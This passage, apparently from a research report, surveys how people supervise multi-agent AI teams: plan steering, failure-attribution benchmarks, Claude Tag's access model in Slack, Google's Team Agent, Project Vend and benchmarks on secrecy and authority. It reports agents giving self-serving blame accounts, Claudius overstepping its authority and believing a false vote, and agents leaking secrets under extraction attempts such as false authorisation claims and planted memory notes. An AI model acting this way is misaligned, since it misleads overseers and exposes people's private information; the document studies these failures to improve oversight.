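A supervisor can also step in earlier and correct the plan. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people a team's plan as a graph, in which each box was a subtask for one of four agents and the arrows showed which results each subtask needed. Thirteen people from an industry research lab each repaired eight plans, some of which contained errors. They could edit the boxes by hand or send written feedback on either the whole plan or a selected part. They could also ask the language model to merge or split boxes.

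Participants weighed effort against control and risk. Editing by hand took the most work but gave exactly the intended change. Feedback on the whole plan was easy, but participants thought it risky because the model might also change parts that were already right. They often used this feedback for a broad change and then repaired details by hand. Of their 178 written messages, 169 told the model what to do, and the other nine described a problem without specifying a fix.

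The researchers had expected the more advanced controls to produce better plans, but participants made slightly better ones with the basic controls. Sessions lasted from 70 minutes to almost three hours, and participants trusted the model's help more as they went on. They examined intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired, they accepted results that merely looked plausible.

He and colleagues also tested the model without people. On maths problems, the model reached the right answer 84% of the time when it revised the whole plan. When it saw and revised only the selected part, the rest of the plan stayed intact but the success rate fell to 55%. Showing the model the whole plan while letting it change only that part raised the rate to 66%. The experiment varied how much of the plan the model saw rather than which agents saw the command, but an operator who privately corrects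 one agent probably runs a similar risk, because that agent may not know what the others need from it.

### Having a model find the step

Because reading logs takes so long, researchers have tried having language models do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the field's standard test, Who&When, which contains 184 labelled failures from 127 agent systems. For each failure, a model has to name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred.

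Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by an imagined correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run has several such mistakes, the earliest one counts. The idea is the same as editing a message and rerunning, but the three experts who labelled the failures had to judge from the logs what a correction would have done. Labelling took them 84 hours in total. Each was uncertain about 15–30% of their labels, and they discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. A model's answer that differs from a label may therefore be another valid explanation.

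The test measures agent accuracy, the share of failures for which the model identifies the right agent, and step accuracy, the share for which it identifies the right step. Agent accuracy is usually higher because a team has few agents but many steps, and a model can identify the right agent but choose the wrong one of its steps. In 2025, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%.

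Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the short logs, which average nine steps, and the long ones, which average 29. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at finding the faulty step in short logs, at 52%, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best in long ones, at 39%. Claude Opus 5 was best at identifying the agent at fault, at 67% in short logs and 82% in long ones. The percentages imply that there were only 28 long logs, so 39% means 11 of them. An operator could use such a model to decide which agent's transcript to read first, but on a long log it still picks the wrong step more often than the right one.

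Specially trained models may do better still. *ASCon* (2026) scored 81.6% for identifying the agent at fault and 63.9% for the faulty step. Its main test set was different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the Who&When scores. *StepFinder* (2026) ranks the candidate steps, giving an investigator a shortlist to check, which is safer than accepting a single answer.

A model's internal activations may also contain more information about a failure than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, an open model. The classifier found the faulty step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the model's own answers under the best prompt. The seven models they examined this way were all small, and users of commercial models usually can't see the activations.

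High scores on such tests can also be misleading. Canale and Soulis cite research showing that always naming the last step would be right 67–96% of the time on some existing tests. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of every run, its causal repair score fell from 45 points to 28. Even when models could choose which step to correct, the best of the 13, Grok 4.7, scored only 51 points, and five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model.

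*VERSE* (2026), which uses reruns to improve the software around agents, reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step. It therefore makes sense to have a model suggest a few possible faulty steps, then rerun the job from each one several times with the correction and several times without. This requires a fuller record than the final conversation. Canale and Soulis report that a newer benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), shows that complete logs and reproducible environments both improve attribution.

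### Asking the agents who was responsible

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) gives a reason to distrust agents' answers about who caused a failure, though asking them would be quicker. The study paired 800 agents in a game in which each player chose a location, and more dangerous locations offered higher rewards. The midpoint of the two choices determined the result for both players. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The study compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

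Like people, the agents took more credit for successes than blame for failures, though their bias was smaller. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests were also less self-serving when they assigned responsibility (a correlation of −0.25). In the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it practically disappeared once the researchers took into account how far apart the partners' choices were. How an agent divided responsibility was therefore a weak predictor of how it would treat its partner.

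Agents claimed more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, much as people did. But the risk of the choice affected agents' claims less after failures than after successes, while the opposite was true for people. The agents' statements therefore matched their choices less closely after failures, which are the cases an investigator cares about.

Okada and colleagues warn against relying on agents' own reports for oversight. Their experiment covers one model, Llama-3.3-70B, in a game with no operator and no workplace mistakes, so it doesn't show how often agents in a working team would blame the wrong colleague. An operator can still use the agents' explanations to decide where to look, then check them against the messages or with a rerun.

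### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, people checked less as the session went on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem is general and gets worse with long use. To supervise agents, people need attention, knowledge of the work and a sense of what the agents are doing. When agents do most of the work, people get less practice at it and lose track of the details. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

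Agents also ask for permission so often that people stop reading the requests, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias, and European law addresses it. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, the next generation of agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make those agents harder to supervise.

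The studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and by He and their colleagues support the claims about misplaced confidence and fatigue within a single session. The evidence for the loss of skill is weaker because it comes largely from other kinds of automation and AI use, and neither study followed supervisors for months. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a potential risk, not something they have observed.

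The tools may be at fault. AGDebugger's users valued being able to rewind a run, and according to the conference summary of the plan-steering study by He and colleagues, people can supervise plans effectively if they can inspect and change the intermediate steps. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that explanations may increase trust in wrong answers and don't help people who are too tired to read them. With Microsoft's new interface, people worked faster and felt surer but accepted just as many wrong answers, which fits that objection.

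Reviewing fewer steps more carefully is more promising. In the online shop that Canale and Soulis simulated, failed runs averaged 66 steps, but a typical run had only about 17 points at which the agent was about to do something irreversible or finish the job. A person who reviewed only those points would have far less to read.

Canale and Soulis tested this kind of review with models as supervisors. Each model saw the run so far, without knowing how it would end, and could replace one action. The two best supervisors raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.5 and 43.5 points, and intervened in only two and three of 25 runs that were going to succeed anyway. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 31 points live, compared with 45 when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards. It often intervened early and had the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. A model's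 skill at explaining failures is therefore not enough reason to choose it as a supervisor. The experiment involved no people, so it doesn't show whether a person would do better with such a model's help or simply accept its advice.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several forms of selective review. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes at once, which spares the supervisor a stream of small requests and makes it easier to see how the changes fit together. The software can require explicit verification before a consequential action and prompt supervisors to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Breaks and rotation protect supervisors' attention, and regular work without AI keeps their skills in use.

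They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Approval rates can't measure this, because a supervisor who approves everything may have excellent agents or may have stopped reading. A supervisor who misses planted errors could take a break or hand over to a colleague. But the method is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of improving their working conditions.

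## Shared channels and direct messages in workplace chat

Most of the teams described so far had one human supervisor. In a workplace chat, several people can command the same agent, and often no one has decided whose orders come first. Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026 and still labels a public beta, works this way in Slack, a workplace chat program organized into channels. Anyone in a company's Slack workspace can usually join a public channel, while a private channel is open only to its members. A direct message (DM) goes to one person or one app.

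A person gives Claude a task in a channel by writing @Claude and the request, and Claude posts the result as a reply in a thread under that message. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each channel has one shared Claude, so a colleague can pick up a conversation where someone else left off.

### One Claude, several sessions

People in a channel interact with one Claude, but the software runs several sessions. Anthropic explains that each thread has its own session and sandbox, a temporary computer where Claude runs code. A channel can also have one session for messages outside the threads. Sessions can read the channel's history but don't share their state directly.

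Suppose a manager at the shop writes in one thread that Claude must not alter the customer table before the audit. Everyone in the channel can read the order, but the Claude session in that thread may be the only one that does. A session in the next thread could look it up, but may have no reason to.

The manager can ask Claude to remember the rule for the whole channel. Claude saves it in the channel's notes, which it reads whenever it works there. But Anthropic lets anyone in the channel change those notes, so a colleague could have Claude forget the rule. A read-only connection to the database would be safer, since no message in the channel can override it.

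Anyone in the channel can redirect a running task by replying in its thread, without writing @Claude again. To withdraw an order, they have to post a new reply. If someone edits an earlier message, Claude gets a note with the old and new versions, but the edit doesn't start a new task. If someone deletes a reply, Claude isn't notified and keeps the version it has read.

### Public channel, private channel and direct message

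The place where someone asks determines the audience, the credentials and the memory.

| | Public channel | Private channel | One-to-one DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the request and result | Anyone who opens the channel | The channel's members | The person who asked |
| Whose credentials Claude uses | Its own accounts, with access set by an administrator | Its own accounts, sometimes with extra access for that channel | Normally those of the person who asked |
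| What Claude remembers | Notes for the channel, and workspace notes that it reads in every channel | Notes for the channel only, though it also reads the workspace notes | Separate notes for that conversation |
| How to stop the work | A Stop button in the thread | A Stop button in the thread | An instruction, as there is no Stop button |

When somebody presses Stop in a channel thread, Claude stops in that thread only, keeps the session and posts a line naming the person who stopped it. The thumbs-down button on a reply also mutes Claude for the whole thread, so people can silence it by accident. An administrator can switch Claude off for a channel or revoke a set of its credentials everywhere, although Anthropic warns that running sessions may keep a revoked credential for a short time.

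In channels and group DMs, Claude has its own account in each connected tool. The sandbox holds no passwords for these accounts. When Claude queries the shop's sales data, for example, the request passes through a checkpoint that compares the destination with the administrator's rules and attaches the credential. Anthropic designed it this way so that the model never has the credential.

When Claude posts a message in another channel, the message includes a line identifying the person on whose behalf it was sent. The line names the last person to address Claude in the original thread, who may not be the person who made the request. If a manager asks for an announcement and a colleague adds "make it shorter" before Claude posts it, the line would name the colleague. The line also links to the original thread, where an investigator should look to find out who made the request.

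### Asking about code that one can't open

Customers keep telling a support worker at the shop that the checkout rejects Irish postcodes. The worker has no access to the checkout's code, which is in a repository, a shared store of program files, on the website GitHub. An administrator has given Claude access to the repository in the public channel #website.

The worker joins #website and asks Claude why the checkout rejects these postcodes. Claude starts a session in a thread, copies the repository into the sandbox, finds the faulty check and explains it in a reply. The worker, who can't open the code, learns how part of it works, and so does everyone else who reads the thread.

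The product is meant to work this way. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes the same case, in which a channel member can't open a repository but can have Claude read it. The company calls the arrangement unusual but necessary for agents that serve many people. When several people steer a task, no single person's permissions are always the right ones, and the agent may still be working after the person who made the request has logged off.

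If Claude then proposes a fix to the code, GitHub shows Claude's app as the author, with a link to the Slack thread where the support worker asked. If Claude only reads the code, it leaves no proposal that links to the thread, and the thread itself is the best evidence of who asked.

In a private channel the result would be the same, except that someone would first have to add the worker. In a DM the request would normally fail, because Claude would be using the worker's own account. But a worker who hasn't connected a Claude account can use DMs for a limited time at the company's expense. Claude then has the same access as in a new channel that worker created, so if the administrator had opened the repository to the whole workspace, Claude could explain the code in a conversation that no colleague sees.

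### What the administrator's log shows

At launch, Anthropic told administrators that they could view a log of everything Claude had done and who had requested each task. Anthropic's help article *What is Claude Tag?* likewise describes a view that lists every scheduled and one-time task. Anthropic's current documentation contradicts both; it says there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked."

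The administrator's Activity page covers scheduled work, saved memory and network requests. It shows which member set up each scheduled job. The export of network requests can miss some, so a missing entry doesn't prove that Claude didn't contact a service.

To trace a single action, an administrator has to start with the log of the tool where it happened, which shows Claude's account, and then find the Slack thread that led to the action. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator can also read full transcripts through an API, including prompts, tool calls and their results. These transcripts come close to the record the beamline's auditors had, but a company on the Team plan doesn't get them.

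### Using a personal calendar in a shared channel

The largest change since launch is to connectors, the links between Claude and outside tools such as a calendar. The summer version of Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* said that personal connectors worked only in DMs. According to *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on a personal website, they have also worked in channels since September 2026.

Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks Claude in a channel to find a free half hour on Thursday. Claude asks, in a prompt only that person can see, whether it may use their calendar. They can refuse, allow it, or allow it on condition that they see every result before Claude posts it. Claude records the work under their name. If a colleague makes the same request, Claude can offer to use the colleague's calendar, but never the first person's.

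Only one person commands a task of this kind, even though it runs in a shared thread. Anthropic designed Claude to treat other people's messages about the task as information rather than instructions. Only the person who requested it can see the Stop button or open the session with the detailed work. This protects the calendar, but a colleague who notices a mistake can't press Stop.

If the person chooses the plain "allow" option, Claude screens each result for sensitive content, such as health information, pay or planned layoffs, and holds back anything it flags. The screen doesn't consider whether others in the channel are entitled to see the result. Anthropic recommends reviewing every result when the topic is sensitive, and Enterprise administrators can require that review for everyone. Administrators can't turn off personal connectors in channels for a whole organisation, so a company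 that wants to keep a service out has to restrict the connector itself.

Two smaller changes affect who sees a command and who gets the credit. Claude now answers in group DMs, which Anthropic did not support at first. When someone asks for a code change in a DM, GitHub now names Claude's app as the author instead of the person, so the repository's history no longer shows who asked.

### The case for working in public

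Anthropic favors public channels, arguing that agents do better work when they can read more. An agent that knows what a team decided in its meetings won't suggest a project the team has dropped, and one that can read other teams' product specifications may find a solution that already works. Anthropic also argues that private assistants waste effort, for example when several employees each have their own agent calculate the same figures.

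Anthropic prefers a few large security boundaries. It draws one around a whole Slack workspace and the documents that go with it, and lets information move freely inside. Deciding about every channel and file separately leaves people and agents guessing what they may share. For sensitive matters, the company suggests a DM or one of Claude's separate apps.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is Anthropic's experience with its own staff and product. Anthropic reports no comparison with teams that kept more of their work private.

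The security company Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) examines access that depends on the channel rather than the person. It cites a warning in Anthropic's documentation that anyone who joins a public channel can use whatever an administrator has granted there. Inviting someone to a channel can therefore matter as much as giving them a password. Tenable advises companies to review a channel's membership and Claude's access there together, and to grant only what the channel needs.

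Tenable also sees an advantage in Claude's shared account, because people can't use their own privileges through it and any changes Claude makes are confined to places an administrator has chosen. But Tenable reported in July that connections to services such as Google Drive reuse the credential of the administrator who set them up. If that is the administrator's everyday account, the channel may reach documents that were never meant for it. Anthropic's June article claims that a shared channel can never become a "side door" into someone's private documents, because Claude doesn't use personal credentials there. Setting up the connection with a separate account for Claude avoids the problem.

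Companies on the Enterprise plan can allow only people with certain roles to give Claude commands, but anyone in the channel can still read its answers. Anthropic said in June that it planned an optional check that would let Claude act only if both the channel and the person asking had access. With that check, the support worker's request would fail. According to the current documentation, Claude's abilities in a channel still depend only on the channel, apart from personal connectors.

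If a public channel becomes private, the workspace notes that Claude already saved from it stay available in every other channel until an administrator deletes them.

Employees also have reason to worry about their privacy. Anthropic keeps a transcript of each session, which can include messages from colleagues who never addressed Claude. Deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from the transcript, and no setting deletes the transcript of a single thread. Enterprise customers can have inactive sessions deleted after a period of at least 30 days. Otherwise, transcripts remain until someone deletes the data for the channel or workspace, or another retention rule applies.

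DMs keep a conversation from colleagues, but Anthropic also stores them as transcripts, and its instructions for reading transcripts on the Enterprise plan make no exception for DMs. If an employee complains to Claude about a manager in a DM, the employer may be able to read it.

### Seventeen people who worked with Team Agent

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, describes how people behave around such an agent. Google's Team Agent could answer questions, file bug reports and schedule meetings, and it also acted without being asked. More than 20 teams at one large technology company used it over five months, and it gave over 11,000 responses.

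In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers, and the others were researchers and managers. They had used the agent for between a week and five months, and the researchers chose both people who liked it and people who didn't. The interviewers had not helped build the agent, although its developers are among the paper's authors. Interviews like these can reveal problems and how people explain them, but not how common the problems are.

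In group chats, the agent sometimes made it harder to get help. One participant described a "bystander effect" in which colleagues stayed silent after the agent reacted to a request because they assumed someone was dealing with it. When the same participant told the team that a poster was going well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished version. The agent had permission to open the file, which was in the team's folder, but misjudged whether its owner wanted it shared. The agent also helped another participant by finding their design document, which had been lost in the chat for a month. A technical lead then approved the document.

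Several people felt watched by the agent, which sent private messages about the tone of what they had written in the group. One participant felt they had to be positive all the time to avoid complaints, and another thought the team might be using its chat less. Some people created chats without the agent, including a group of leads who moved their hiring discussions there.

These reactions are a problem for Anthropic's argument. A public channel gives an agent context only if people keep talking there. If they move their candid conversations elsewhere, the agent can't read them, and colleagues may lose access too. Teams could instead mark individual messages with #NoAgent so the agent doesn't read them, which hides less than a separate chat does.

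Team Agent's developers kept one-to-one conversations out of the agent's context for the group. This protected confidences but prevented people from giving the agent private background for its work with the team. One participant compared the agent with a human programme manager, who could act on what people said in private without repeating it. Similarly, the lead in the shop couldn't plan around an order that only the coder had received.

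Participants weren't sure that a looser rule would work either. Some teams used one agent, with one memory, in several chats, and people worried that it would repeat something from a 20-person chat in a 1,500-person chat. One participant pointed out that even engineers can't always tell which information they may share widely.

The agent could start private conversations as well as reply in them. To prevent unwanted messages, each team could set an allow list of members who had agreed to be contacted. One participant still complained of unwanted messages and didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. All members had signed a consent form before the agent joined their team, so this person may have forgotten or misunderstood it, or an administrator may have set the list without asking. Qadri and colleagues don't establish which. The software could enforce the list but not check that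 the people on it had consented. Prompting each person directly, as Claude Tag does for personal connectors, relies less on the administrator.

It was also unclear who was in charge of the agent. One participant compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. The same participant had told the agent to respond less often, and it had agreed, but the participant had no way to see whether or where it had saved the instruction.

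### The imposter CEO

With so many people giving orders, someone can also claim an authority they don't have. This happened in a small shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's offices for AI agents to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the experiment, in which Claudius ran the shop, Clothius designed merchandise, and Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets for Claudius in a Slack channel for the two of them. Employees dealt with the agents over Slack, and many tried to trick them.

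While employees were voting on a name for the new chief executive, one called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another claimed that their entire part of the company had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. That employee then proposed "Big Mihir" instead. Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that Mihir had been elected to run the business. The project's overseers had to take back control and give the job to Seymour Cash.

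Claudius accepted a report of votes when it could have asked to see the votes themselves. A label showing who sent a message, like those in Claude Code, would not have prevented this, because the sender was a real employee and only the claim was false.

Claudius also overstepped its authority. When an employee reported thefts from the shop's fridge, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A colleague objected that Claudius had no power to employ anyone, and it backed down, adding that the chief executive would have had to approve the hire anyway.

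That approval might have been easy to get. Seymour Cash was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals.

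In the onion and security officer cases, a second person corrected the agents, which supports handling such matters where colleagues can see them. But the agents had believed the first person just as readily. Anthropic doesn't report that the agents checked either objection, and a confident but wrong one might also have persuaded them.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, which were old models by late 2026, and their customers were unusually determined to mislead them. The incidents therefore show how a shared agent can fail, but not how often a current one would. Anthropic found that it helped to give the agents separate roles and to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Anthropic also gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so every purchase had to go through a person, whoever claimed to have authorised it.

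## Do agents keep secrets and obey the right person?

Access rules like those in Slack limit what an agent can open, but don't stop it from repeating confidential information it has read. An operator who gives one agent a private command relies on that agent to keep it secret and to follow it even if someone else orders the opposite. Researchers have measured both behaviours, but in none of the experiments described below did an operator send a private command to a working team.

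### Deciding what to tell whom

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts groups of three to five agents into 160 invented workplace situations. Each agent starts with facts the other agents lack. It may share some of these facts with everyone and some only by direct message, and it must keep some secret.

In one situation, three agents plan a round of layoffs. The human resources (HR) agent knows the layoff policy, and the finance agent knows the savings. HR also knows that one employee is on protected leave, which it must not reveal. In the run that YS and colleagues describe, the manager's agent asked finance instead of HR about the policy, and HR identified the employee in the public channel.

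Another language model judges each conversation, and the researchers combine four measures into one score between 0 and 1:

score = [DA × IA × EFF × (1 − CPV)]^(1/4)

- DA (disclosure alignment) is the share of its facts that an agent shared through the right channel or correctly withheld.
- IA (inquiry alignment) is the share of the facts it needed that it requested from the right agent through the right channel.
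- EFF (efficiency) is higher the earlier those facts arrive.
- CPV (critical privacy violations) is the number of serious leaks divided by the number of private facts in the scenario.

The first three are averages over the agents. To illustrate with made-up numbers for the layoffs, suppose HR handles one of its two facts correctly and leaks the other, while the other two agents make no disclosure errors. DA is then (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.83. If only finance asks the right agent for what it needs, IA is 0.33. With one leak among four private facts, CPV is 0.25, and with an efficiency of 0.9 the score is 0.66. The score would be 0.74 if HR had kept the secret, but 0.87 if HR had leaked it and every agent had asked the right agent for what it needed. A team can therefore score well while leaking an important secret, so an operator with a secret to protect should check the leaks separately.

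The best of the six models, GPT-5, scored 0.62 with help from a "coach", an extra call to the same model before each turn to work out what the other agents know and want. People who played the roles in five of the scenarios scored 0.84 and leaked nothing. The agents lost most of their points by not asking questions. In 80% of the cases where an agent failed to request a fact properly, it had never asked for it.

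With a basic prompt, 31% of scenarios across all the models contained at least one serious leak, compared with 13% with the coach. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the judge sometimes counted just mentioning a topic as a leak. With the basic prompt, the agents sent only 12.6% of their messages privately, although the prompt told them to use private messages for sensitive matters. An agent that receives a confidential order in private may therefore discuss it in the group.

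### How much an instruction helps

Telling an agent exactly what to keep secret reduces leaks less than an operator might expect. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) ran 200 negotiations in *MAGPIE*, each among three to seven agents, in which private facts affected the deals each agent could accept. In one version, the agents had to judge for themselves which facts were sensitive. In the other, their instructions listed the facts they must not disclose and the penalties for doing so. The table gives the share of private facts that leaked.

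| Model | Not told what was sensitive | Told not to disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

These figures include hints as well as complete disclosures. For GPT-5, the instruction cut complete disclosures from 10.1% to 5.0%, but hints only from 25% to 20%. In one negotiation over renewable energy, a GPT-5 agent sent a private message explaining its hurry by mentioning a big project it was supposed to keep secret. The coder in the shop could make the same mistake by telling the lead that it can't touch the customer table "until the visitors have gone".

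Newer models still leak secrets when someone tries to extract them. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested complete agent systems, with memory, files and tools, that serve several groups of people. Every trial included an attempt to extract protected information, such as a false claim of authorisation or a misleading note planted in the agent's memory. In the agent program OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed protected information in 29% of trials and Qwen 3.8 Max in 47%, although both completed about 96% of the legitimate tasks. Leaks are probably rarer in ordinary work, where nobody is trying to cause them. Chen and colleagues also found agents acting on permissions that had ended, for example after someone's role changed.

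*Loose Lips* (2026) reports that models leaked more secrets as a conversation went on, and that leaks rose with task completion. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, leaked more than non-reasoning models. Juneja and colleagues also found that negotiators who leaked more tended to complete more of the task. But GPT-5 leaked the least of their five models and generally completed the most, so a capable agent doesn't have to leak secrets to complete its task.

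### Leaks behind a clean answer

An agent can pass a secret to its teammates even when its answer to the user contains nothing sensitive. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that included a patient's complete medical record when it asked another agent to verify an appointment. It then sent a harmless appointment confirmation.

Researchers tested teams of a lead agent and workers on five older models, including GPT-4o, and looked for private facts that the task didn't require. These facts appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs, in shared memory in 46.7%, and in messages between agents in 68.8%. An auditor who read only the final answers would have missed leaks in 41.7% of all runs, or about three in five of the runs that leaked.

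El Yagoubi and colleagues count a fact as leaked even if it went only to another agent in the same team. Although such a leak would be a minor problem for many companies, this strict standard is right for private commands, because the teammates aren't supposed to know.

*MNC*, short for Minimum-Necessary Communication (Xu, Fan and colleagues, August 2026), proposed a way to limit what agents share with each other. The application's developers define several forms that a message could take, such as a full explanation, a summary or a bare result. Before an agent sends anything, the software picks the least revealing form that still lets the recipient do its job. In a scheduling task, the lead would receive a free time slot but not the reason the other times were unavailable.

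The software also attaches a contract to the message. The contract sets the purpose, recipient, permitted contents and expiry time, as well as where the information may go next and whether an agent may store it in memory. A monitor outside the model checks these terms whenever an agent tries to forward, log, store or retrieve the information. An agent that derives something new from the information can tighten the terms but not loosen them.

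The first two columns of results come from 600 runs of the *MAGPIE* negotiations per method. "Attacker's gain" is how much more accurately the best of five attacks inferred the secret with access to the team's internal traffic as well as the final output. The last column comes from a separate test of forbidden forwarding, logging and storage.

| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain | Forbidden uses that went through |
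|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 37.3% | 32.6 points | 97.6% |
| Rewriting the message only | 32.5% | 6.3 points | 99.9% |
| MNC | 56.7% | 3.5 points | 0.4% |
| MNC with a limit on total disclosures | 47.3% | 2.6 points | 0.4% |
| The same, with a trusted intermediary | 37.8% | 1.7 points | 0.3% |

Rewriting a message removes most of the secret, but the recipient can still pass on what remains. The contract prevents this because the monitor enforces it regardless of what the agents decide.

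The higher completion rate is less certain to carry over to other teams. Xu and colleagues used small models with seven or eight billion parameters, which may have handled short messages better. In another test, where some tasks needed evidence drawn from the private facts, MNC reduced forbidden disclosures from 58.4% to 4.2% of cases, but the completion rate also fell, from 86.5% to 68.4%. Developers must also think of suitable messages in advance, which is easier for appointments than for open-ended programming.

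MNC can also forbid logging, but an operator shouldn't use that option for commands, because an investigator may need the record.

### When two people give different orders

An agent that serves several people also has to decide whose order to follow. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe this as choosing the action a that gives the largest weighted total of benefits to the users:

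maximise Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), with a restricted to the permitted set F

Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user i, given that user's private information Cᵢ and authority pᵢ, and wᵢ is the user's weight. The set F excludes actions that break a rule, such as giving someone information they aren't entitled to or granting a junior person's request over a senior person's conflicting one. The researchers fixed the weights and rules in advance, so their tests measure whether models follow a stated order of authority, not whether they can judge whose interests should come first.

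The first test gives the agent requests from several people at once. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models while an engineer asks to continue it and blog about the progress. The agent has to list the requests it accepts and then carry them out. The researchers score its choice with a measure called F₁:

F₁ = 2 × (correctly accepted requests) / (accepted requests + requests it should have accepted)

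If the agent should accept two requests and accepts both, plus one it should refuse, its F₁ is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2), or 0.8.

In the second test, the agent guards a resource such as a salary database. It has to answer the HR director but refuse the engineer, who may falsely claim to be authorised or pretend to be someone else. In the third, the agent arranges a meeting between people who don't all state their availability at the start. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, and the table shows five of them. All scores are out of 100.

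| Model | Choosing requests (F₁) | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 | 64.4 |

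The best models nearly always chose the right requests, but most models made more mistakes carrying them out when the users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 when the requests were compatible and 86.8 when they conflicted. The disagreement may not be the only cause, because some of the requests in the conflicting cases may have been harder. In a follow-up with four older models, the researchers removed the competing users and left only the senior person's request. Two weaker models improved, but GPT-5.2 stayed about the same and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse.

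Job titles can also affect whose authority a model follows. The researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title in each group and told the agent to ignore titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for carrying out requests fell 6.7 points, while the other three models tested were unaffected. A junior employee who supervises a team of agents should therefore check that the agents don't defer to a director who joins the chat.

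Agents tended to protect private information less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol protected almost everything, but largely by refusing people who were entitled to an answer.

Whether an agent guards information better in a private conversation depends on the model. The researchers reran the second test with only one user speaking to the agent. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker, but in none when legitimate users were also making requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better alone with the attacker, where its privacy score fell by 6.6 points over a conversation, compared with 20.2 points when there were several users.

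The clearest improvement came from having one person speak for everybody. When a single organiser answered for all the participants in the meeting test, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models. A group of colleagues could settle their disagreements first and have one operator give the orders. But the simulated organiser had everyone's calendar, and a real one may forget what a colleague wanted. Giving the agent a register of each user's authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts was less reliable. It raised one model's score by 7.3 points, lowered another's by 5.8, and had no clear effect on the other two.

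### The cost of secrecy

Agents that keep secrets well can still make a team work badly. In the scheduling games of *CalBench*, agents that said little about their users' calendars protected privacy. But their teammates didn't know how inconvenient each change would be, so they couldn't share the inconvenience fairly.

In November 2026, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues tested a more extreme case in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a store where they could save and read values. Two of the tasks depended on each other. For example, each of the two agents had to multiply the digit sum of its own number by that of a number only the other agent had. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

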